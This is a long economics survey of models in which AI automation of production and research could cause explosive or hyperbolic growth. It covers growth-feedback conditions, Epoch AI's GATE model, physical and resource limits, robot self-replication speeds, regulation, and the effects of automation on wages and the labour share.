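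That question is central to the debate over *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel's critique of the hyperbolic view. Garfinkel tests whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model, and rejects this. He also gathers radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman replies that growth need not be proportional to output to be hyperbolic, since any B above zero is enough. But he accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these episodes may all be in the past.

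Episodes would not rule out another acceleration. A participant in the same discussion points out that a sector can grow steadily for a long time before it affects overall growth. If an automated part of the economy doubled every one to two years, it would add about 5 percentage points to overall growth once it made up a tenth of output. World growth would then appear to jump, even though the automated sector had been growing steadily.

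The slowdown since the 1960s is a stronger reason not to project the old trend forward. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and co-authors fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated, partly as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate has fallen by about half since 1968, and the population was a little over 8 billion in 2023. Slate Star Codex's blog essay *1960* describes the economic version of this trend, a near-straight line that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century until the trend broke.

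Yakovenko finds that population growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000, after a long period of slower acceleration. He expects population to peak at about 8.2 billion in 2030. The 2030 date comes from his choice of formula, which replaces the hyperbolic curve's infinity with a maximum in the same year, but the slowdown is visible in the data without the formula.

Kremer's mechanism can explain both the acceleration of growth and the slowdown, which happened because higher output stopped leading to more people. Roodman's one-variable model cannot explain both, so its date of 2047 is a poor forecast. The historical record reasonably supports the idea that growth accelerates when more output can create more sources of ideas, but it doesn't show whether machines can become such a source.

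### Software, chips and general research

The condition above treats technology as a single quantity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) separates it into a network of research sectors that make each other more productive. The three most relevant here are software research, which makes AI more efficient; chip research, which raises the quality of each chip; and general research, which improves the rest of the economy.

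The amount of work AI can do depends on software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips. Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Here f is the share of work that AI does in production (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and general research (A). Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in one kind of research, with λ set to one.

To see where the terms come from, suppose that AI labour rises by 1 per cent. Research effort in software rises by f_S per cent, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S per cent better. In the same way, chips become f_H/β_H per cent better. More AI labour in production raises output by f_Y per cent once capital has caught up. General technology improves by f_A/β_A per cent, which raises output by f_A/((1 − α)β_A) per cent after capital has adjusted. The extra output pays for proportionally more chips.

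Better software, better chips and more chips each increase the amount of AI labour, so the left side of the condition is the further percentage increase in AI labour that an initial 1% increase eventually causes. If it is above one, each round of feedback is larger than the last. If AI works only in general research, the condition reduces to f_A/(1 − α) > β_A, which is Trammell and Korinek's condition with f_A in place of ξ.

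The table uses β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1, with α at one third.

| Where AI works | Contribution if AI does all of the work | Automation needed if AI works only there |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.48 | Not enough even at 100% |

If AI does the same share of the work everywhere, the threshold is 1/7.48, or 13%. If it works only in software and chip research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17%. At these thresholds the sum equals one and growth is exponential, so explosive growth requires slightly higher shares.

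The low thresholds are due almost entirely to chips. Trammell and Korinek explain that the efficiency of semiconductors has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the number of semiconductor researchers has grown only a fifth as fast. This implies a research feedback ratio (λ/β) of about 5 if chip makers did not benefit from advances in other industries. If they did, the true ratio is lower. Raising β_H from 0.2 to 1 would raise the threshold for automation everywhere from 13% to 29%, and the one for software and chip research from 17% to 50%.

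For software, estimates of the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in the number of researchers are close to one. A review that Trammell and Korinek cite finds that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly than efficiency. This puts the ratio a little above one.

Besiroglu describes a different approach based on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed improvement by having the new version play the old one. He and his co-authors compared the number of tests, as a measure of research effort, with the computation that the successful changes saved. When effort grew twice as fast, the rate of improvement slightly less than doubled, so the ratio was a little below one. Chess programs provide unusually good data but may be a poor guide to research on large AI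 models.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how quickly an explosion could happen, using recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

With the values above, full automation of software research contributes exactly one to the sum. If the number and quality of chips stayed fixed, software would improve at a steady rate, because greater efficiency would offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Production adds 0.05, chip research 0.25 and general research 0.02, for a total of 1.32. A small amount of automation in these sectors therefore turns steady growth into explosive growth.

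The result depends less on chips than the earlier thresholds did. With β_H at 1, the sum would still be 1.12. But if β_S were 1.5 instead of 1, software research would contribute 0.67 and the sum would be 0.99, just below the threshold. The lower end of Tadepalli's range for the returns to software efficiency, 0.45, would put the sum further below the threshold.

The time is also short because AI is already improving fast. In Aghion and colleagues' simple hyperbolic equation, with a feedback strength (φ) of 0.3, a quantity that starts growing at 3% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the world economy, takes 111 years to reach infinity. A quantity that starts by doubling every year, roughly the recent rate of improvement in AI software, takes about five. The date of the singularity therefore depends heavily on whether recent trends in AI continue after people stop doing the research.

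The baseline model's weakest assumption is that no task is a bottleneck. Tasks in each sector combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, so ever more AI labour in a few tasks can make up for a lack of people in all the others. If AI does 5% of the work in chip research, a millionfold increase in AI labour doubles total research effort. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would raise it by only 11%.

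Such bottlenecks would make the small contributions from the other sectors shrink towards zero as AI labour became abundant. The sum would fall from 1.32 to 1, and growth would be steady rather than explosive. Bottlenecks within software research, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, could lower the sum further.

Davidson and colleagues reply that the result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. The task model from the section on production gives an idea of how quickly that might be. For AI's share of the work, measured by cost, to stay constant, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks must grow at (1 − σ) times the growth rate of AI labour. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency doubles, AI labour grows 5.2-fold. With σ = 0.5, the ratio must then grow 2.3-fold a year. The share of tasks that AI can do would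 have to rise from 5% to 11% after one year, 21% after two and 38% after three.

In the third year, AI would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated this rate at 1.7% a year for American private business, which is why growth rises so slowly in their simulation of past patterns. AI could plausibly automate computer work much faster than that, but chip factories, laboratories and most production also involve physical tasks, for which a tenfold acceleration is much harder to justify. The reply is mathematically correct, but it makes the forecast depend on a rate of automation that nobody has yet observed across the economy.

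### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, adds investment decisions to the loop by connecting three modules. In the first, investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and software. The second converts the resulting computing power into automation. The computation used to train AI systems determines which tasks they can do, and the computation used to run them determines how many digital workers are available. The third combines these digital workers with people, capital and a fixed factor to produce output, part of which is reinvested.

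An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximise the value of consumption over time. Users can change the assumptions, including how much computation full automation requires, how quickly returns to research diminish and how much it costs to expand chip production rapidly.

GATE leaves out growth in technology unrelated to AI. Erdil and colleagues explain that including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, and the planner's calculation cannot easily handle unlimited future consumption. AI therefore does no general research in GATE, which corresponds to f_A = 0 in Davidson and colleagues' condition. The model also caps the efficiency of chips and software, so it can produce very fast growth but is not designed to reach a singularity.

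Epoch AI's announcement of GATE reports growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. Investment in computing can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much, because the planner anticipates the gains from later automation.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) examines how growth depends on the share of tasks that AI can do. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to be able to do about 50% to 70% of them. The default settings treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 (ρ = −0.65).

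Such weak links limit the size of the gain from automation, but growth can still be fast because automation happens so quickly in the model. At an elasticity of 0.6, unlimited machine labour in 30% of tasks would raise the total supply of work about 2.5-fold. That would mean growth of about 20% a year if the gain took five years, but less than 2% a year if it took 50.

Potlogea and Ho expected bottlenecks to slow the model more than they did. Making tasks much stronger complements usually did not prevent explosive growth. They then added three obstacles together:

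- Developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks.

Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. These tests make the qualitative result more convincing, but they all still assume that any task can eventually be automated with more computation.

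The model's predictions for its first years are hard to believe. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion. Allowing for research benefits that developers cannot capture hardly changed the planner's investment. Adding uncertainty about automation reduced it to 15% of world output, still far above actual investment.

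The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. Potlogea and Ho regard the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they acknowledge that the model may be missing something investors can see. One possible omission is the need for robots. GATE assumes that software can replace people in every task without extra equipment. If physical work also requires new machines, early investment in chips is less valuable than the model implies. Another possible omission is a shortage of data, since the model assumes that developers always have enough.

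Leaving out other technology, by contrast, makes the growth estimates too low. Epoch AI therefore presents the results as conditional on their assumptions and more useful for understanding the direction of change than for predicting exact numbers. It also warns in the documentation that the program can fail to find the planner's best choice for some settings, and advises users to check surprising results by changing the inputs slightly.

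## Land, energy, construction time and the problem of infinite output

No economy can produce infinite output on a finite planet, so a model in which output becomes infinite must be wrong about its last moments. Economists who use such models argue instead that growth would accelerate for a long time before any limit stopped it. In the first section's hyperbolic example, growth starts at 2% a year and output becomes infinite after 50 years. Growth passes 30% a year in year 47, when output is only 15 times its starting level. If scarce resources capped output at 100 times its starting level, the economy would reach the cap half a year before the model's output becomes infinite. If the cap were ten times the starting level, growth would never exceed 20% a year.

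The date at which a model predicts infinite output therefore matters less than how many times output could double before reaching a limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review nine objections to explosive growth. They accept that some resource must eventually stop growth and ask whether that would happen before growth reached 30% a year.

### A fixed factor in an automated economy

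Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, W, to the automated economy. They call it land, but it could be any resource that investment cannot multiply:

Y = A · F(K, L)^ᾱ · W^(1 − ᾱ)

Here A stands for technology in general, F combines capital and labour, and ᾱ is the share of income that goes to everything except land. Once machines can replace workers, capital makes up nearly all of F. In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output while land does not grow at all, so

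g_Y = g_A + ᾱ · g_Y, which gives g_Y = g_A/(1 − ᾱ)

With 1% technology growth and a land share of 5%, output grows by 20% a year. In today's economy, investment can increase capital, which has a share of one third, but not labour or land, so the same formula gives 1.5%. Automation thus raises growth about 13-fold even though land stays scarce.

Steady improvement in self-replicating machines leads to double-exponential growth when no factor is fixed, but a fixed factor such as land makes growth settle at a constant rate. That rate would fall sharply as the land share rises, from 50% a year with a share of 2% to 10% with a share of 10%. Land also makes it harder for wages to rise, as the next section explains.

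The formula's 20% is only the long-run rate, and the economy approaches it very slowly. Suppose capital growth starts at 15% a year, with the same saving and depreciation rates as in the earlier example of perfect substitution. Crowding more machines onto the same land cancels three quarters of the gain from better technology, so capital growth takes about 65 years to reach even 17.5%. By then, output would have grown more than 40,000-fold. For any period worth forecasting, how fast machines can build more machines matters more than the long-run rate.

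The example also shows a weakness in the production function, which has an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else. Even without technical progress, this economy could accumulate about a trillion times as much capital on the same land before all its saving went to replacing worn-out machines. That is not physically credible, so the formula is reasonable only while resources remain fairly plentiful.

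If machines also do research, a land share of 5% does not rule out hyperbolic growth. Capital still has an exponent of 0.95 in production, and the previous section showed that with an exponent this high, machines need to do only a small part of the research for growth to be hyperbolic.

### When resources become a bottleneck

Resources limit growth much more severely if they are gross complements to all other inputs. In the next table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between resources and all other inputs, and resources start with 5% of income. The supply of resources and the efficiency of their use stay constant while all other inputs grow.

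| σ | Highest possible output, relative to the start | Output when resources earn a third of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 300 |

The last column shows roughly where acceleration ends. When machines do all the research, growth speeds up as long as the resource share is below λ/β, which Bloom and co-authors put at about one third. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same estimate and conclude that, for growth to speed up, inputs that investment can multiply need an exponent of at least 0.68 in production. Today's resource share is far below the one-third limit, but with σ at 0.25 it would reach it before output doubled.

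Technology that saves resources can raise the ceiling on output. Getting twice as much from each tonne of metal or unit of energy has the same effect as doubling the supply. Once resources are the bottleneck, however, output can grow only as fast as this technology improves. Trammell and Korinek show that growth then eventually slows if λ is below β, even if production and research are both fully automated. If the number of useful technologies is finite, growth stops.

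Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, according to an estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite, and the share is not noticeably rising. Resources may still be hard to replace, since studies of energy often find an elasticity well below one over short periods, though a much higher one over long periods. Trammell and Korinek infer that the share has stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to save resources. An economy growing ten times as fast would need such inventions to arrive about ten times as fast.

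It is unclear whether the short-run or the long-run elasticity would apply to such an economy. The two differ partly because existing equipment is designed to use a certain amount of energy. If the capital stock doubled every year, half of it would be less than a year old, so old equipment would matter little. But somebody would still have to develop more efficient designs.

### How far away the physical limits are

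Trammell and Korinek report that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu put the fraction at about a thousandth in one calculation and a ten-thousandth in another. They add that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. From these figures they conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if resource use rose in proportion. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 17.5 years.

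Capturing the energy is harder than these comparisons suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times today's energy use. Panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would need five times that area. The panels in their calculation would contain about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and estimated resources. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more, but at concentrations too low to mine profitably today.

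Such low concentrations could be a serious problem for some metals. In the discussion of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader estimates that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers minerals a weak constraint because mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth. This argument is convincing if costs rise tenfold, but not if they rise a hundredfold, unless manufacturers could find substitutes.

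Waste heat sets a firmer limit. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If nuclear plants or other sources added heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight, the surface would warm by roughly 0.7°C, ignoring climate feedbacks. Heat equal to all incoming sunlight would warm it by more than 50°C. The table shows how soon energy use would reach these levels if it started at one five-thousandth of incoming sunlight.

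| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until 1% of sunlight | Years until 100% of sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 | 430 |
| 20% | 21 | 47 |
| 30% | 15 | 32 |
| 100% | 6 | 12 |

Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but they cannot collect more sunlight than reaches the ground. Moving into space would postpone this limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar farms there could increase energy use more than a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. Expansion beyond the solar system could not exceed the speed of light, so the volume of space within reach would grow at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

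Once energy use stops growing, output can keep growing only if people get ever more value from each unit of energy. If output grew 2% a year, they would need 400 million times as much value per unit after 1,000 years. Physics therefore makes even today's growth rate very hard to sustain for a millennium. But it limits the number of doublings (about 12 on Earth), not their speed, so physical output could still explode, though on Earth the explosion could last only years or decades.

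Erdil and Besiroglu think physical limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century. They estimate that the Earth could power enough computation for 10^17 virtual workers, about ten million times the present population. Even if each worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, the Earth could power a thousand to ten thousand times as many workers as there are people.

### Intelligence that outgrows the machines

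A limit could bind much sooner if AI advanced quickly while physical equipment did not. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector, with output P, and an intelligence sector, with output I. The intelligence sector does everything that people or machines can do remotely. Total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

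Here τ is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ is below zero because the two outputs are gross complements. As I grows without limit, Y approaches τ^(1/ρ) · P. If both sectors have equal weight, each initially produces one unit, and σ is 0.5, ten times as much intelligence raises output by 82%, a hundred times as much raises it by 98%, and an unlimited amount only doubles it. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article in the online publication Transformer, illustrates the idea with a baseball player who could not reach every ball even with an infinitely capable brain.

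The sectors could diverge because their costs fall at very different speeds. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot halved about every 13 years, falling from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025.

Their evidence for saturation is less persuasive. They note that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, and that generative AI saved American workers only 1.4% of their time. The 1.4% figure comes from surveys in late 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. They also cite the declining productivity of researchers, but this would be just as well explained if ideas were getting harder to find as if physical inputs were scarce. None of these findings measures the elasticity between the two sectors, so they borrow a value estimated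 for capital and labour in manufacturing. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, treat saturation as a limiting case and call the degree of complementarity highly uncertain.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that physical production does not keep pace. If AI could run machines that build more machines, P would grow and raise the ceiling. Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote work requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. People already steer surgical robots and underwater machines from a distance, so the main obstacle has been control rather than hardware. Even if Binder is right, saturation could hold back growth for the years it takes to build the machines.

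### How quickly factories and robots could reproduce

Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow from government tables that record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder replaces human workers with robots and chips, assumes no new technology, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. Binder finds that output could double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change this, because they make up only a small part of output.

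American capital is worth about 2.9 years of output. If machines did all the work at no extra cost and people reinvested all output, capital would grow by roughly 34% a year before depreciation and 29% after it, doubling in a little over two years. Binder's economy grows faster because it no longer builds houses or shops and produces only what it needs to expand. If it reinvested half of its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

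The first doubling would take several years because the economy would start with very few autonomous robots. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Oil would run short after output had grown severalfold. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time at today's production costs would be closer to two years than one.

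The disputed premise is that machines can do every job in these industries. Binder replies that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That requires nearly everyone to be able to do the remaining task and to live where it is done. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, comments that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

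Researchers at the organisation Forethought estimate similar speeds using other methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, although Tesla completed its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and used three quarters of their capacity to do so, their number would double every 2.5 years.

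They also calculate that a $100,000 robot doing the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year would pay for itself in under six months. This shows that investors would want robots, but it is a poor measure of how fast robots can multiply, because it assumes today's wages and the price of robot work would fall as robots became common.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that much faster reproduction is possible. Flies show that complex machinery can copy itself quickly, but they eat food that other organisms have made, whereas a robot economy would have to mine and refine its own materials.

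Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect expansion to begin before robots are ready, with AI directing human workers. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, based on three rough estimates: a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations, and another doubling from more people doing manual work. With factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, output would rise 4.5-fold. In the next stage, robot factories would copy themselves about once a year. They still expect this stage to be slower than progress in AI, because robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency and building a robot takes longer than improving software.

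### Delays in construction

Fast growth also requires investment to turn quickly into working equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu model the delay by letting actual investment adjust gradually to the amount people want to invest. If growth without any delay would be g₀ and the average delay is 1/η years, their equations imply

g = [−η + √(η² + 4ηg₀)]/2

| Average delay | Growth rate, if 30% without delay | Doubling time, if one year without delay |
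|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 21% | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 16% | 2.4 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu describe the effect of a few years' delay as minor. That is reasonable for an economy that would otherwise double every year, since even a five-year delay leaves its growth close to 30%. But if growth without delays were only just explosive, a one-year delay would bring it below the threshold for explosive growth.

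They add that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so explosive growth would require only twice the fastest rate on record. But China could copy designs and buy machines from richer countries. An economy at the technological frontier would have to develop many of its own, though with help from AI.

### Regulation

Governments could lengthen these delays or forbid some uses of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to work more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, Britain tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating and machines from being exported, but smugglers defeated the bans. Binder argues, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, that a single country that allowed automated industry would soon outproduce all those that did not.

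The British case shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, which is a different problem from several governments restricting it at home. A permissive country would also need large numbers of chips, machine tools and power stations. If the countries that make these goods refused to sell them, the permissive country would have to build those industries itself and could lose some or all of its head start. Regulation is therefore more likely to prevent an explosion if the main industrial powers agree on it, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such an agreement would last for decades.

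### How likely the objections are to succeed

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of their nine objections is to prevent explosive growth. "Unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 33%, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

| Objection | Rating | Main premise behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Countries will not give up large gains for decades |
| Land, energy and other scarce inputs | Unlikely | Investment can multiply most of what production needs |
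| Slow automation | Unlikely | Full automation follows within 30 to 40 years of AI's first large effects |
| AI that people cannot rely on | Unlikely | Few tasks will keep needing human supervision |
| Growth that statistics miss | Unlikely | Statistical agencies will correct large errors |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Adding digital workers is enough, even without new ideas |
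| Preference for human work | Very unlikely | It covers only 5% to 10% of tasks |
| No acceleration from earlier inventions | Very unlikely | Only AI makes labour something investment can multiply |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | Present use is far below them |

Several of these ratings depend on the speed of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people insisted on human work for a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one third, automating the rest would still raise output eightfold. Growth would be explosive if this happened within eight years, but only about 5% a year if it took 40.

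They also use history to estimate the chance that scarce inputs will hold back growth. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the first farming societies, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, the limit on population growth. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower this figure because most measurements put the returns to capital and labour together well above the 0.68 that explosive growth requires, and because a rapidly growing stock of digital workers could produce explosive growth for a time even if a bottleneck lay ahead. The estimate is based on a single earlier bottleneck, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

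Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do most or all of the work people do. If the nine objections were independent, the ratings would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none succeeds. They argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, for example because very capable AI would find ways around several bottlenecks at once. This makes it more likely that all nine fail, but nobody has measured how closely the objections are linked.

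## Wages, the labour share and ownership of capital

Full automation pushes labour's share of income towards zero in nearly all the models described so far, because the stock of machines can grow without a matching increase in the number of workers. Total wages can still rise, since they equal labour's share multiplied by total output. If output grows by 20% a year while labour's share shrinks by 15% a year, total wages rise by 2% a year (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02). If the share shrinks by 20% a year instead, total wages fall by 4% a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on how easily machines can substitute for workers, which technologies improve, and whether land or other resources are scarce.

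### Abundant machines and the average wage

With the constant-elasticity production function, the wage (what the last unit of labour adds to output) is

w = (1 − α)B^ρ · (Y/L)^(1/σ)

If the productivity of labour, B, stays constant, a 1% rise in output per worker raises wages by 1/σ per cent. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold rise in output that comes entirely from more and better machines, assuming a constant workforce and an initial labour share of two thirds.

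| σ | Wage, relative to the start | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 27% |
| 2 | 10 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.7% |

At σ = 2, workers are ten times richer even though their share of income has fallen by 90%. Wages stagnate only if substitution is perfect and B does not grow.

More capital cannot lower the average wage in any economy with constant returns to scale and only two inputs, capital and labour. An extra machine adds its own return to output, and it either lowers the return on existing machines or leaves it unchanged. Because payments to capital and labour add up to total output, whatever the owners of existing machines lose goes to workers.

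Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the local population, wages return to their old level once investors have built equipment for the larger workforce. If the skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other, and local workers' total wages must rise, although local workers in the occupations the immigrants enter may still lose.

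### When robots take capital away from workers

Wages can fall if better robots persuade investors to stop equipping workers. Trammell and Korinek call such technology labour-depleting. In their example, one sector uses only robots and the other combines workers with equipment:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α(BL)^(1 − α)

Here z is the fraction of capital used as equipment, and A is the yearly output of one unit of robots. Investors move capital between the sectors until both earn the same return. When A rises, they convert equipment into robots until equipment is scarce enough to earn A too. This leaves workers with less equipment, and their wage is proportional to B · A^(−α/(1 − α)).

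The next table shows an economy with 300 units of capital, a constant workforce and α equal to one third. In the first row, robots are not quite worth building.

| Output per unit of robots (A) | Equipment | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 300 | 100 | 67 | 67% |
| 0.22 | 106 | 114 | 47 | 41% |
| 0.44 | 38 | 167 | 33 | 20% |

Output rises by two thirds while wages halve. Further saving would not restore them, because investors would put all new capital into robots. Wages rise only if labour in the ordinary sector improves fast enough:

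g_B > α/(1 − α) · g_A

With α at one third, B must grow at least half as fast as A. If robots improved by 10% a year, B would have to grow by more than 5%, compared with roughly 2% in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

A similar condition applies in the earlier model, in which rising wages make robots profitable. Once firms in that model use robots, wages are proportional to Aθ^(−α), where A is the general level of technology and θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital replaces. If the price of robots halved every three years and A stayed constant, wages would halve every nine years. A would have to grow by almost 8% a year to keep wages constant.

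### Land and scarce skills

A fixed factor such as land also makes it harder for wages to rise. Each new machine takes up some of the land, which lowers the value of what machines and workers produce with the rest. If all technical progress takes the form of better machines, wages are proportional to Y^(1 − ρ/ᾱ), where ᾱ is again the share of income that goes to everything except land. Wages then rise with output only if ᾱ > ρ.

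With a land share of 5%, wages rise with output if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 20. At σ = 2, a hundredfold rise in output would raise wages ninefold, compared with tenfold if land were unlimited. Under perfect substitution, the same rise in output would cut wages by about a fifth, and they would eventually approach zero. A larger land share lowers this threshold, so at 20%, wages fall once σ exceeds 5.

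Trammell and Korinek point out that scarce skills can play the same role as land. People with skills that machines lack then grow richer, while those who compete with machines and cannot acquire these skills may not. So far, AI has not consistently favoured the most skilled. Studies they cite found that it narrowed productivity differences in coding, customer service and writing, but widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

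### Wages on the way to full automation

Wages could rise for much of the transition and then fall near its end. In 2024, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this by ranking tasks by complexity and letting machines take over increasingly complex ones. If complexity has no upper limit and enough very complex tasks exist, people always have work that machines cannot do, and wages can keep rising. If complexity has a limit, machines eventually take over every task. In the scenario Trammell and Korinek discuss, this happens within a finite time, and wages rise, fall and then stagnate at a low level.

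The task model from the section on production shows why. The example economy has three units of capital, one worker and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do. These tasks are scarce compared with the automated ones, so an extra hour of human work is valuable. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the remaining ones until those are no longer scarce. When 75% of tasks are automated, a worker's labour is worth only as much as one unit of capital.

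More capital delays the fall in wages and makes it steeper. With 19 units of capital, the wage would peak at 7.5 when machines did 78% of tasks and fall back to 1 when they did 95%. Korinek and Suh found that wages can decline well before full automation if machines learn new tasks faster than people accumulate capital.

Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, because automating more tasks today has the same effect as making workers more productive. They object to the prediction of a low final wage. The wage in the example ends at 1 only because the example assumes that one worker can do as much of every task as one unit of capital. That ratio cannot be inferred from real data, which measure labour's contribution to output but do not separate the weight on human work from the productivity of each worker.

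With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling both labour's weight and its productivity cancels out, leaving today's production function unchanged. Once machines are perfect substitutes, however, the wage equals the weight multiplied by the productivity, so doubling both quadruples the wage and halving both cuts it to a quarter. All three versions fit the same data, so a forecast that wages will end up below today's depends on a number that nobody can yet estimate.

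### Wages tied to the cost of computation

Another way to find the final wage is to calculate the cost of replacing a worker with computers. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power (including the energy and machinery for physical work), and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

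Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for output to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and design, can stay constant without holding growth back. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

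If all work is bottleneck work and everyone has the same skills, output approaches

Y = A(Q + cL)

Here Q is the supply of computing power, A is what one unit of it adds to output, and c is the amount needed to replace one worker. Labour and computing power are additive because a worker who does a task frees c units of computing power for other uses. Output therefore grows in step with computing power, while the wage approaches the constant Ac. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since firms would otherwise automate that work.

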